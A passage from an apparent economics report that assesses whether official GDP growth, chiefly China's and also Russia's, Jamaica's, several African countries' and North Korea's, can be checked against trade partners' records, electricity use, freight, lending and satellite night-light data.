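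The test cannot detect a government that adds two points to growth every year. If true growth in three successive years is 4%, 7% and 4%, the average is 5% and the deviations from it are −1, +2 and −1. The government reports 6%, 9% and 6%, which raises the average to 7% but leaves the deviations unchanged. The test would also miss growth multiplied by a constant factor, as in Martinez's estimate of 1.35 for autocracies. Multiplying makes the deviations larger, but Fernald and colleagues divided each series by its own standard deviation, which cancels the factor.

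Keeping the trends would create a different problem, because imports can grow more slowly than the economy even when official growth figures are accurate. Suppose an economy grows by 6% a year while domestic suppliers replace foreign ones, so that imports fall from 25% of GDP to 20% over ten years. Imports then grow by only 3.7% a year. An economist who took import growth as a direct measure of GDP growth would wrongly conclude that the government had overstated growth by more than two percentage points a year.

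Even over the business cycle, imports do not always reflect the domestic economy. Some of China's imports are components for goods it then exports, so a slump in American demand can reduce imports while Chinese households spend as before. Trade policy can have the same effect. The San Francisco Fed now warns that partners' figures were probably more informative before about 2018, when trade disputes may have begun to disrupt them. The figures have become a less reliable benchmark since Fernald and colleagues used them to choose their eight indicators, all of which come from Chinese sources.

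### Rebuilding Russia's trade after 2022

Russia's customs service stopped publishing import and export statistics in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its head, Vladimir Bulavin, called this a temporary measure to prevent misleading estimates and speculation about imports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year-Long Pause* (2023). A year later, the service announced it would resume publication. The missing figures covered a large part of the economy. Export revenue equaled 35% of GDP in 2021, according to the Bank of Finland, and many industries depended on foreign technology and parts.

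After Russia withheld its customs data, outsiders rebuilt much of the record by adding up what other countries reported selling to Russia and buying from it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Made in Eurasia* (2022) used figures from 45 partners and found that Russian imports were about 40% lower in March 2022 than a year earlier, and almost 50% lower in April. *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that imports were recovering by October. The value of Russia's exports had risen in the spring, partly because world commodity prices were high.

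The most durable of these reconstructions, *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), uses data from 38 countries that had accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, was still updating it in November 2026. If the 38 countries report exports to Russia of $16 billion in a month, dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of $20 billion for Russia's total imports. The estimate is accurate only if Russia's trade with all other countries has changed at the same rate, and sanctions gave traders a strong reason to move business to countries outside the sample.

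Some of Russia's trade moved to large economies whose figures are easy to follow. Russia's share of Chinese exports rose from about 2% before the invasion to 3%, according to Bruegel's *Emerging countries have replaced most of Russia's lost trade with advanced economies*. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that Turkey had replaced the United States as a supplier, and that China and the Eurasian Economic Union had replaced the EU. Besides Russia, the union includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

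Armenia and Kyrgyzstan do not make most of the machinery and electronics that Russia used to buy from Europe, so large deliveries of these goods from the two countries were probably re-exports. The French trade research institute CEPII (2025) describes how sanctioned products reach Russia through countries that have not imposed sanctions. The products on the EU's sanctions list range from wood and fertiliser to thermal imaging equipment. More than a fifth of them, including helicopters and radio equipment, have both civilian and military uses.

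Partners' records can reveal this kind of diversion, but only indirectly. Suppose EU exports of a machine part to Russia fall from $100 million a year to nothing, while exports of the same part to Kyrgyzstan rise from $2 million to $40 million. If Kyrgyz industry has not changed, most of the extra $38 million has probably gone to Russia. However, some may be for Kyrgyz firms that used to buy the part from a wholesaler in Moscow and now import it directly. Kyrgyzstan's export records can't reliably show how much went on to Russia, because the two countries belong to a customs union and goods cross between them without ordinary customs declarations. Bruegel's sample includes Kazakhstan but not Armenia, Georgia or Kyrgyzstan, so its tracker could miss goods sent through those three countries.

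Russia's military needs more goods than smugglers could carry in suitcases. A Kyiv School of Economics study, KSE (2026), examines 50 types of goods that Ukraine's allies consider critical to the war, and notes that evading controls on this scale usually involves fairly ordinary commerce. Large volumes require trading companies, carriers and invoices, so they are more likely to leave some trace in another country's export figures.

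Russia has since removed more of its own trade data. The Insider (2025), an investigative news outlet, found that Russian customs had stopped recording many types of goods in its central import database. According to a summary of the investigation on benborges.xyz (2025), imports in roughly 180 categories now appear as zero, including computer hardware, integrated circuits and navigation equipment. The EU or the United States has banned the export of all these goods to Russia. The change happened all at once, which would be unlikely if Russian firms had simply stopped buying.

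A false zero is easy to spot if a partner still reports sales of the same product. But partners publish national totals, which don't identify the importing companies as the Russian database did, so gaps in that database make it harder to find out who bought the goods. Partners' totals are also an imprecise replacement for Russia's. The Bank of Russia points out that Russian customs totals leave out cars imported by private individuals, which the selling country may count as exports, and that countries record gold and ships' fuel differently.

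The reconstructed figures are also a poor guide to Russian GDP. Fernald and colleagues could treat a fall in China's imports as a sign of weaker demand. But Russia's imports fell in 2022 partly because Russians could no longer buy things they still wanted, after foreign governments banned sales and over a thousand multinational companies stopped doing business there. Applying the Chinese method to that spring would have greatly exaggerated the recession.

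### What partners cannot see

A partner's government may have no reason to falsify its trade figures, but its exporters might. In the 1990s, Taiwan did not allow direct trade with mainland China, so its firms often listed Hong Kong as the destination for goods going to the mainland. Export controls create a similar incentive today. KSE mentions smugglers who used dummy servers to disguise American AI chips on their way to China. If an exporter lies about the product or the destination and the importer doesn't correct the record, the two countries' records may agree and both be wrong.

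Partner data can also arrive later than domestic figures. When Fernald and colleagues finished the 2019 version in August, they had Chinese indicators up to June but partners' exports only up to the previous December.

Services are a larger gap in partners' records. A consultant's report or a software subscription does not pass through customs, so countries estimate trade in services mainly from company surveys and bank records, which are harder to match between partners. Imports of goods are also a weak guide to the output of domestic services. In American data for 1986 to 2016, import growth had a correlation of 0.9 with growth in goods output, but only 0.6 with growth in construction and 0.5 with growth in services.

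Trading partners' records can't be used to check anything a country both produces and uses itself. If a government falsely reports a harvest that was eaten at home, or a motorway built with local cement, foreign customs services have no figure to compare with the claim.

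## Do electricity, freight and other indicators support China's official growth?

Economists who doubt China's GDP figures also compare them with Chinese records of power use, freight and lending, to cover what China makes for its own use. The best-known set of these measures is the one used by Li Keqiang, who was running Liaoning province in March 2007 and became China's premier six years later. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) quotes an American diplomatic cable, published by WikiLeaks, reporting Li's remark that GDP figures were "man-made". Li said he judged his own province by electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans, and added with a smile that other statistics were "for reference only". He thought railways and banks kept fairly accurate records because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest.

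### The Li Keqiang index

The Economist turned the remark into an index. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, describe it as a simple average:

index = (electricity growth + rail freight growth + loan growth) ÷ 3

If electricity output grows by 4%, rail freight falls by 3% and loans grow by 11%, the equally weighted index is 4%. This does not mean that GDP grew by 4%, because loans are measured in current money, rail freight consists largely of coal and other bulk goods, and the only basis for the equal weights is that Li named three indicators. To get a growth estimate, economists have to fit the index to past GDP growth, and the only GDP figures available are the official ones. Bloomberg has used a version that gives 40% of the weight to electricity, 40% to loans and 20% to freight.

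China's National Bureau of Statistics compiles GDP, while the figures for electricity, rail freight and loans come from the power companies, the railways and the central bank. These figures are still only partly independent, because the state owns the grid companies, the railways and the largest banks. The government can also tell banks to lend more when the economy slows, so even accurate loan figures may rise as growth falls.

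### Falling energy use, 1997 to 2000

Doubts about Chinese growth are older than Li's remark. Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, noticed that official GDP had grown by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use had fallen by 12.8%. If both figures were right, China needed 30% less energy per unit of output after only three years. Earlier periods of fast growth in Asia looked very different:

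| Period | Real GDP (% change) | Energy use (% change) | Consumer prices (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–61 | 52.8 | 40.1 | 10.6 |
| Taiwan, 1967–71 | 49.7 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| Korea, 1977–81 | 21.6 | 33.6 | 111.7 |
| China, 1987–91 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 46.6 |
| China, 1997–2000 | 24.7 | −12.8 | −1.8 |

Rawski found other oddities in the figures for 1998. Farm output rose in all but one province, despite some of the worst floods of the century. Industrial production rose by almost 11%, although output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Investment grew by 13.9%, but steel use and cement output grew by less than 5%.

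Rawski used air travel to estimate an alternative growth rate. Domestic passenger traffic grew by only 2.2% in 1998, even though airlines were offering discounts of 30–40% and their customers' incomes were probably rising faster than most. Rawski argued that GDP could not have grown faster than passenger traffic, but the official growth figure was 7.8%. This is a weak upper limit, because firms may cut business travel in a year when other industries do well. He estimated total growth from 1997 to 2001 at between 0.4% and 11.4%, compared with an official 34.5%, and called his estimates little more than guesses.

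The energy figures then turned out to be partly wrong. Wallace notes that the government had ordered many small coal mines to close for safety reasons, and those that stayed open had good reason to hide their output. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* cites a survey that found over 100 million tons of unreported coal from township and village mines in 2000, about a tenth of official national output. Oil and electricity use had kept growing throughout. In figures the statistics bureau issued in 2003, energy use fell by about 6% between 1997 and 2000, less than half the fall in the figures Rawski had used. The correction weakened his case, but it still implies a 24% drop in energy use per unit of official GDP, which is hard to explain.

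Movshuk (2002) traced exaggerated growth in this period to political pressure on local officials and to an outdated method that would understate inflation even if officials reported honestly. Clark and colleagues report that later assessments by Perkins and Rawski (2008) and Holz (2013) judged Chinese data to be generally accurate, so Rawski had become less sceptical. A national economic census in 2004 also gave provincial growth figures some support. Economists disagree about how much credit officials deserve for this, because their exaggeration may have offset growth in services that they had failed to count.

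### Power use when provincial leaders change

During the financial crisis, Chinese electricity output fell to 10% below its level a year earlier, while reported GDP growth dropped only to 6.8%. Wallace found this suspicious, but a slump in industry reduces power use much more than GDP. If, for example, industry produced 40% of GDP and used 75% of the electricity, a 10% fall in industrial output and 8% growth in the rest of the economy would raise GDP by 0.8% and cut power use by 5.5%. The actual gap was much wider, but one episode is not enough to tell false reporting from an unusual recession.

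Wallace therefore looked for a pattern that would repeat. He expected provincial leaders to exaggerate most around a change of leadership, when promotions were at stake, and to leave the electricity figures alone because few people paid attention to them. For 30 provinces between 2000 and 2009, he calculated

gap = reported GDP growth − growth in electricity consumption

In years when a province got a new governor or party secretary, the gap was about one percentage point wider. The result held after adjusting for industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector. The effect was similar or slightly larger in quarterly data on electricity production.

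This test's strength is its timing, since a shift from steel to services has no obvious reason to follow the political calendar. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about half a point, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points. One of the controls, industrial growth, also comes from provincial statistics that the same leaders could have influenced. And because the test compares some years with others, it would not detect exaggeration that stayed the same every year.

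China's national statistics bureau has distrusted provincial figures since 1998. Clark and colleagues found that provincial GDP added up to 5.6% more than national GDP on average between 2004 and 2013. But provincial and national growth rates were much closer before adjustment for inflation than after it. From this they inferred that the bureau more or less accepted the provinces' nominal growth and applied its own deflator. If so, some local exaggeration would have reached the national figure.

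### Using night lights to choose the weights

Clark and colleagues wanted better weights for the Li Keqiang index than a third each, so they used night lights to judge which indicators followed true growth most closely. They compared provinces within the same year because the national light series was too unreliable to estimate China's growth directly. It jumped in 2010, when a more sensitive satellite came into use, and was erratic in other years.

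The method works as follows. As before, y is true growth and x the growth of light. Let g be the growth of an indicator such as freight, where

g = βy + e_g

If the errors in the indicators have nothing to do with the errors in light, an indicator moves with light only because both follow true growth. It follows that

cov(g, x) = β cov(y, x)

cov(g, y) = β var(y)

The ideal weights would come from regressing true growth, y, on the indicators. This requires the covariance of y with each indicator, which nobody can calculate without knowing y. But that covariance equals the covariance of light, x, with the same indicator, multiplied by var(y) ÷ cov(y, x), and this factor is the same for every indicator. Regressing light on the indicators therefore gives coefficients in the same proportions as the ideal regression.

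In data for 2004 to 2013, the coefficients were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for rail freight and 0.275 for loans. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 33%, 8% and 59%. These are only proportions, so Clark and colleagues fitted the weighted average to official national growth from 2005 to 2012 and used the resulting line to estimate growth at the end of 2015, when the financial press was full of stories about a Chinese crash:

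| Basis of estimate | Growth in the year to the end of 2015 (%, in logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Official GDP | 6.6 |
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights | 6.3 |
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights, combined with GDP | 5.9 |
| Three indicators, weights from lights | 8.2 |
| Three indicators and GDP, weights from lights | 7.2 |

The claim that official figures understated growth depends on an estimate that gives bank loans most of the weight. This weighting raises the estimate for 2015, when lending was still growing fast but rail freight was falling steeply and electricity growth had slowed. If Chinese firms were by then borrowing more for each unit of extra output, the weights from 2004–2013 would make growth in 2015 look too high.

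The method may also give loans too much weight, because loans pay for buildings and buildings add light, whether or not the rest of the economy grows. Clark and colleagues tested for this by adding the output of farming, industry and services to the regression, and the estimate remained 8.2%. But Chinese statistics put construction in the same broad sector as manufacturing, so the test doesn't fully separate the two.

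The level of the estimate also comes from official data, so any steady overstatement between 2005 and 2012 would carry over into 2015. None of the four alternative estimates shows a sudden crash in late 2015, and the paper is better evidence against such a crash than for growth above the official rate.

### Power use and GDP in 2025

The current dispute is whether China is growing at 5% or at little more than half that rate. Official growth for 2025 was 5.0%, in line with the government's target. According to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), the Bank of Finland's BOFIT put growth for the year roughly one point lower, and estimated 3.3% for the last quarter against an official 4.5%. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) gives the lowest estimate, 2.5% to 3.0%. Rhodium is a consultancy selling research on China, so it gains from offering clients something they can't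 find in the official release. That is a reason to check its working, and it publishes enough detail for others to do so.

Electricity use also rose by 5.0%, to 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). This is weaker support for the official figure than it looks, because the link between power use and GDP is changing. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, attributed part of the rise to prolonged heat and to households switching to electric appliances. Power for charging and swapping vehicle batteries grew by nearly 50%, and internet services, which include data centres, used over 30% more. Drivers who switch from petrol to electric cars use more electricity without travelling further. Myllyvirta and Schaepe (2026), in *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth*, estimate that electric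 vehicles made up 12% of vehicles on Chinese roads by the end of 2025, up from 9% a year earlier.

A shift towards services has the opposite effect, because an office needs much less power than a steelworks for the same output. Electricity use can therefore grow faster or slower than GDP, and equal growth rates may be a coincidence.

A match between electricity growth and official GDP growth is stronger evidence when power use and GDP normally move closely together. Suppose electricity growth typically differs from GDP growth by about two points in either direction, and the differences follow a bell curve. A 5% rise in power use is then almost twice as likely if GDP grew by 5% as if it grew by 2.75%, the middle of Rhodium Group's range. That is weak evidence for the official figure. If electrification also adds two points a year to power use, the 5% rise fits Rhodium's estimate slightly better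 than the official figure.

### Did investment rise or fall?

Rhodium Group builds its estimate from the spending side of GDP. It estimates household consumption from retail sales adjusted for prices, government consumption from the finance ministry's spending data, and net exports (exports minus imports) from trade figures and trade prices. The table compares the contributions to growth in percentage points. The official figures cover the first three quarters of 2025, and Rhodium's cover the whole year.

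| Component | Official | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Government consumption | 0.8 | about 0.4 |
| Investment and net exports together | 2.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Total | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

Rhodium estimates that net exports alone contributed 1.7 points, so investment must have subtracted between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about investment. The consultancy relies mainly on official data here too, so its estimate is more a judgement about which Chinese figures to believe than an outside measurement.

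China publishes two main measures of investment. Fixed-asset investment is a monthly total of spending on projects, and gross capital formation is the measure that goes into GDP. Myllyvirta and Schaepe point out that in 2025 fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8%, its first drop in 35 years, while gross capital formation rose by 2%.

Fixed-asset investment and the investment counted in GDP can differ even if both are accurate. Fixed-asset investment includes purchases of land, which GDP leaves out because buying land produces nothing new. Suppose developers spend 100 billion yuan in one year, including 30 billion on land, and 92 billion the next year, including 20 billion on land. Fixed-asset investment falls by 8%, but spending on buildings and machines rises from 70 billion to 72 billion yuan, or nearly 3%. Chinese land sales fell by more than 20% in 2025, so some of the gap must come from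 this. The two measures also treat second-hand equipment and unsold stocks differently.

Rhodium Group doubts that such differences explain the whole gap, which widened sharply in the third quarter. It notes that the bureau has not explained the gap. Other evidence of weak investment includes a fall of over 75% in new property construction since early 2021 and record low growth in lending. Loan growth, which had made 2015 look strong to Clark and colleagues, was only 6.3% in the year to November 2025.

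But Rhodium also concedes that the figures for fixed-asset investment had been too high in earlier years and then fell so fast that their reliability is in doubt. If local officials had padded the figures and then stopped, the recorded fall would be steeper than the real one. Such a change is plausible, because in December 2025 the People's Daily quoted Xi Jinping telling officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion. The size of Rhodium's correction is therefore less certain than its direction.

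### Can new industries replace property?

Tian, Wright and Feng (2026), in *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, also from Rhodium, found that electric cars, batteries, solar panels and other new industries had not filled the gap that property left. They used official tables of what industries buy from and sell to one another. Between 2023 and 2025, property, traditional infrastructure and petrol cars shrank from about 23% of GDP to 17%, while new industries, including artificial intelligence and robotics, grew only from 5.5% to 6.3%.

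The old group shrank by 6.1 trillion yuan and the new group grew by 1.6 trillion. Official GDP rose by 10.1 trillion over the same period. For that figure to be right, the rest of the economy would have had to grow by 14.6 trillion, or about 7.5% a year before adjusting for prices. This estimate is rough because the industry totals mix sales, output and investment.

However, these totals are in current prices, and the prices of many new products have fallen sharply. The number of lithium-ion batteries produced more than doubled, while the value of that output rose by only 25%. Real GDP is supposed to count the extra batteries at constant prices, so new industries add more to real growth than to growth in the yuan totals.

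Myllyvirta and Schaepe used prices from 2022–2023 and a broader list of sectors that includes railways and power generation. They found that clean energy made up 11.4% of GDP in 2025 and supplied more than a third of its growth. They warn that this contribution to real growth will shrink when statisticians adopt newer, lower prices. Their work makes a high growth rate more plausible, but it does not test the official rate, because they take 5.0% as given when they calculate that growth would have been 3.5% without clean energy.

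### How much depends on the deflator

China had been in deflation (falling prices) for ten quarters, and Rhodium Group also argues that no economy has ever grown by 5% a year during years of persistent deflation. This claim is too strong, since most estimates for the United States in the 1870s show rapid growth with falling prices. But deflation usually accompanies weak demand, and it makes the choice of deflator important.

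In the totals that Tian and colleagues use, official GDP grew by 3.8% a year in current money between 2023 and 2025. Official real growth was 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025, so the official deflator must have fallen by about 1.1% a year. If prices had been flat, real growth would have been 3.8%. For real growth to be as low as Rhodium's estimate of 2.75%, prices would have had to rise by 1% a year, but Rhodium describes them as stagnant or falling. Its estimate can therefore be right only if official GDP is too high even in current money.

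BOFIT's smaller correction doesn't require this. The institute keeps official GDP in current prices but replaces the official deflator with other price indices. It reports a range because it tries several combinations of them. The official deflator's fall of about 1% is plausible, since consumer prices had barely changed in three years and producer prices fell by 2.6% in 2025. But a one-point error in the deflator would explain BOFIT's gap, and such an error is easy to make and hard for outsiders to find.

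### The case for the official figures

Economists at the US Federal Reserve, who were not speaking for the Fed, have defended the recent official figures. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) estimates growth from the movement shared by a large set of indicators, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and partners' exports to China, much as the San Francisco Fed's index does. This measure fell by five points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth hardly moved. The two have stayed close since the start of the pandemic, and both were about 5% at the end of 2024. Rhodium Group, by contrast, puts growth for that year at 2.4% to 2.8%.

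Barcelona and colleagues attribute the strong growth to factories and exports. Industrial production was above its pre-pandemic trend, although retail sales were well below theirs. Net exports contributed more to growth between 2020 and 2024 than in any other five-year period since the financial crisis.

Their measure takes its long-run trend from official GDP and uses the other indicators only for fluctuations around that trend, so it can't detect steady overstatement any better than the San Francisco Fed's index can. But Rhodium says the overstatement began with the property slump in 2021. Such a sudden break should have opened a gap between the lines, so the lack of one is evidence against Rhodium's claim. That evidence is weaker if the model treats several years of weak indicators as normal and measures fluctuations from that lower level.

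### The first nine months of 2026

China set a growth target of 4.5–5.0% for 2026, its lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*. Official growth for the first three quarters was 4.6%, within that range. Quarterly growth slowed from 5.0% in the first quarter to 4.3% in the second, then rose to 4.5% in the third. EconoTimes' *China's GDP Grows 4.6% Through September as Investment Falls* (2026) reports that fixed-asset investment fell 7.2% from a year earlier and property investment fell 20.6%. Retail sales of goods rose only 1.1%.

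Other official figures were much stronger. Industrial output grew by 5.3%, services by 5.2% and the value of imports by 22.3%, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Imports had barely grown in 2025, so the increase could reflect reviving demand. But a global energy shock had also raised fuel prices, which increases the value of imports even if the quantity stays the same.

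Nominal GDP rose by 5.7 trillion yuan, or 5.6%, to 107.1 trillion. With real growth at 4.6%, the official deflator must have risen by about 1%, so the argument that deflation rules out rapid growth no longer applies. But the gap between official and outside estimates remains. BOFIT's *Slight rise in China's official 3Q growth figure* (2026) puts third-quarter growth more than one percentage point below the official 4.5%, though its scenarios vary widely. By its calculations, growth slowed during the year and did not recover in the third quarter.

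Xinhua also reports that energy use per unit of GDP fell by 3.1%. Combined with GDP growth of 4.6%, this implies that total energy use rose by 1.4%. This is less strange than the drop in energy use that Rawski noticed, when energy per unit of GDP appeared to fall by 11% a year. But the 3.1% fall is calculated using official GDP, so it doesn't independently support official growth. If GDP had grown by only 3.5%, the same energy use would mean a fall of 2.1% per unit, which is just as believable.

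### What agreement among the indicators can show

Adding more indicators provides less assurance if most of them come from the same government. BOFIT, Rhodium and the Fed economists all start mainly from Chinese official data, but their estimates of growth in recent years still range from under 3% to about 5% because they make different assumptions about prices, investment and the long-run trend. Martinez's estimate that autocracies overstate growth by 35% on average can't be used to choose between them, because an average is little guide to any single country.

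Agreement among these indicators is mainly useful for ruling out extremes. Industrial output, exports and electricity use all grew in 2025, which would be very hard to reconcile with a shrinking economy. But the indicators can't reliably separate 3% growth from 5%, because power use, freight and lending can each grow two percentage points faster or slower than GDP for ordinary reasons.

Contradictions between official statistics can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the true growth rate. China's statistics bureau publishes both fixed-asset investment and capital formation, which should differ only by items it can list. If it published a full reconciliation, with amounts for land, used equipment and inventories, outsiders could check whether those items explain the gap. Until it does, the gap is better evidence of a problem in the official accounts than any match between GDP and electricity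 is of their accuracy.

Overstated growth will become only a little easier to detect as the gap in GDP accumulates. Rhodium Group estimates that China's real GDP was about 11% below the official level by 2025. If official growth remained two percentage points too high each year, the gap would reach nearly 20% by 2030. Even a gap that large would be hard to confirm with night lights, since Henderson and colleagues' results imply a typical error of about 19% when lights are used to predict a country's growth over thirteen years.

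## Can these checks find growth that official figures leave out?

Most of the tests described so far look for exaggeration, but the same records could reveal growth that a government has missed or hidden. If electricity use, imports or night lights grow much faster than reported GDP, the official figure may be too low. This gap is harder to interpret than one where they grow more slowly than GDP, because such proxies often grow faster than GDP for ordinary reasons, and because a government can hide evidence of growth more easily than it can invent it.

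### When a proxy outruns GDP

In poor countries, the most common ordinary reason for light to grow faster than reported GDP is electrification. When a village gets its first streetlights, its recorded light rises from nothing, although its farmers may earn no more. Suppose a country's light grows by 20% and its reported GDP by 3%. If the elasticity of GDP with respect to light is 0.3, the extra light implies GDP growth of 5.6%, so the official figure looks too low. But if a streetlighting programme supplied half of the extra light, the other half implies growth of only 2.9%, which is close to the reported 3%.

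Stockpiling has a similar effect on trade records. If a government buys ten million barrels of oil and stores them, its trading partners report a surge in exports. The purchase adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians add the oil to the country's stocks and then subtract it as an import. Anyone who took the partners' figures as a sign of demand would overestimate the country's growth.

More light than expected from official GDP would be more surprising in a country such as France, where light has fallen while GDP has grown, than in a poor country. But statisticians miss the most output in poor countries.

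Growth is also harder to find when a government deliberately hides it. The government might only need to fit blinds in a factory or buy machines through a company in a third country.

### Jamaica in the 1990s

Jamaica's official growth averaged 0.3% a year in the 1990s. An IMF study of electricity consumption, which Henderson and colleagues cite, concluded that this was 2.7 percentage points too low. Over ten years, that difference would raise total growth from 3% to 34%. The study attributed the gap to the informal sector, businesses such as street stalls and unregistered workshops that use power but don't appear in official records.

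Informal output would have had to grow very quickly for total output to grow by 3% a year while the official part grew by 0.3%. If informal businesses produced a third as much as the official economy at the start of the decade, their output would have had to grow by between 8% and 9% a year, more than doubling by the end of the decade.

Estimates of this kind usually assume that electricity use and output grow at about the same rate, but changes in household use can easily make the rates differ. If new fridges and air conditioners added one percentage point to annual growth in Jamaica's electricity use, the estimated understatement of its economic growth would fall from 2.7 points to 1.7.

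Other evidence also suggests that the official figure was too low. The World Bank (2004) called the 1990s a paradox because poverty fell without growth, and suggested that GDP growth might be underestimated. Unrecorded output would explain the paradox, but so would an increase in money sent by relatives abroad, which raises incomes without raising GDP. The IMF's *Jamaica* (2006) looked for real causes of the slow growth, which was puzzling because investment had been high, and found that public debt was partly responsible. Some understatement seems likely, but 2.7 points is better read as an upper estimate.

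### Three African countries

Night lights produced gaps of a similar size in three of the African countries that Henderson and colleagues studied. The gaps look alike, but the evidence behind them is very different. Working backwards from each prediction through the fitted line, as with Myanmar, gives the change in each country's light:

| Country | Official growth (% a year) | Predicted from lights (% a year) | Implied change in light over thirteen years (%) |
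|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | −0.71 | 2.89 | 2 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | −0.52 | 3.05 | 8 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1.82 | 4.91 | 120 |

Burundi's lights hardly changed, so its predicted growth is little more than the 2.8% a year predicted from the line for any country with unchanged lights. Officially, its economy shrank by about 9% over the period, and a country of farmers with few lamps could shrink that much without getting darker. Much the same applies to Congo. Only Côte d'Ivoire's lights grew far more than its official figures suggest, and electrification could explain some of the difference.

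Roger's estimates from night lights were close to official growth for Africa as a whole from 1992 to 2013. If African statisticians had generally been missing growth, his estimates should have been higher than the official figures. The economist Alwyn Young had argued from household surveys that official figures missed a "growth miracle" in Africa, but Roger found little sign of one.

African statistics have missed output. Roger notes that at least 14 countries overhauled their methods after 2000, which raised their recorded GDP by around 20% on average. But the higher level does not show when the missing growth took place.

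### Staying below the aid ceiling

Statisticians usually leave out output by accident, but a government whose income per head is near the ceiling for the World Bank's cheapest aid has a reason to do it deliberately. Andrew Kerner, Morten Jerven and Alison Beatty tested for this in *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* (2017) by checking whether reported incomes per head were unusually likely to fall just below the ceiling. They found signs of this among countries that depended heavily on aid.

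Their approach avoids the problem of electrification. There is no reason for new streetlights or good harvests to leave a country's reported income just under a line that the World Bank moves every year. The approach also fits Martinez's finding that signs of exaggeration appeared only after countries had passed the ceiling.

However, such a test can detect only small adjustments near the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is $1,000 and a country with a true income of $1,020 per head reports $990. It has understated its income by 3%, which lowers reported growth by about three points in the first year. Growth then looks normal for as long as the country keeps understating by 3%, and looks about three points too high in the year it stops. A government that was hiding a third of its economy would be far from the ceiling, so the test would not detect it.

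### North Korea's brighter nights

North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. Outsiders mostly rely on estimates from South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, which bases them on intelligence, foreign trade agencies and data from the South's unification ministry. The bank put North Korea's 2024 GDP at 36.97 trillion won, or about $24 billion, according to Herald Business' *Xi's Pyongyang visit shines spotlight on North's growth* (2026). It estimated that GDP grew 3.7% from 2023, the fastest growth in eight years.

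Some experts think the Bank of Korea is too optimistic about North Korea's growth, but others have found the opposite. Asia Economy's *Analyzing North Korea's Economy Using Satellite Nighttime Light and Maritime Traffic Data* describes work by the South Korean researcher Daul Kim, who applied the relationship between light and income in other countries to the North and found faster growth since the mid-2000s than the bank had.

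In June 2026, news outlets reported that night light in North Korea had tripled in five years, but they disagreed about which area the figure covered. bne IntelliNews' *North Korea's unlikely economic revival reshapes life in Pyongyang* applies it to the whole country, repeating a study cited by the Wall Street Journal. Sky TG24's *Come fa la Corea del Nord a crescere?* (2026) applies it to Pyongyang alone.

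With an elasticity of 0.3, a tripling of national light implies 39% more GDP than in a country whose lights had not changed. If only Pyongyang's light had tripled, and the city had started with half the country's total, national light would have doubled, which implies 23% more GDP. Five years of growth at the Bank of Korea's 2024 rate would add 20%. A tripling in the capital alone could therefore be roughly consistent with the bank's estimate, while a national tripling would suggest that the bank had missed a good deal of growth.

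In Daily NK's *Satellite images show Pyongyang glowing, outskirts dark* (2026), the South Korean satellite analyst Bruce Songhak Chung compared the capital's average VIIRS readings for April 2020 and April 2026. The article appeared in August, so it is probably not the study behind the June reports, but the result is similar. Pyongyang's lit area grew from 21,315 to 50,995 hectares, or 2.4 times, and its total brightness rose 3.4 times. Brightness per lit hectare therefore rose by only 44%, and most of the increase in total brightness came from land that used to be dark. In the American data that Gibson and colleagues studied, newly lit land was the part of the signal that followed GDP.

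### Growth, or power moved to the capital?

Chung argues that national power generation has stagnated and that the regime has diverted electricity from the provinces to show off new apartment blocks, so he does not think the lights show a better economy. Almost three-quarters of Pyongyang's area stayed about as dark as before.

*Beyond Pyongyang* (2026), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, gives some reason to doubt that diversion is the full explanation. It found that the country as a whole became brighter between June 2023 and June 2026. The provincial capital Haeju and Kim Hyong Jik, a poor rural county, both brightened by more than the national average, although the county is so dark that small errors in the satellite data matter. The country had also opened several solar plants, and recent visitors to Pyongyang reported no blackouts. If Pyongyang were simply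 taking power from everywhere else, the provinces should have become darker. They may have darkened before 2023, in the part of Chung's period that 38 North did not examine.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. Moon's *Dark North Korea* cites an earlier study by Daul Kim, which found that sanctions had reduced North Korea's light by about 5.4% a year from 2017. Three years of such falls would have left light 15% lower by 2020. If light tripled from that level, it would still reach two and a half times its 2017 level, so recovery from sanctions explains only a small part of the increase.

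Officials have sometimes used lights to impress outsiders. Residents of a city on the Chinese border told Radio Free Asia (2021) that the authorities had ordered them to keep their lights on until 10 p.m. so that people across the river would not think the country was struggling. The order raised the price of solar batteries, because residents had to supply the power themselves. It would have had little effect on VIIRS readings, which are taken hours later, but lighting monuments and new streets all night would affect them.

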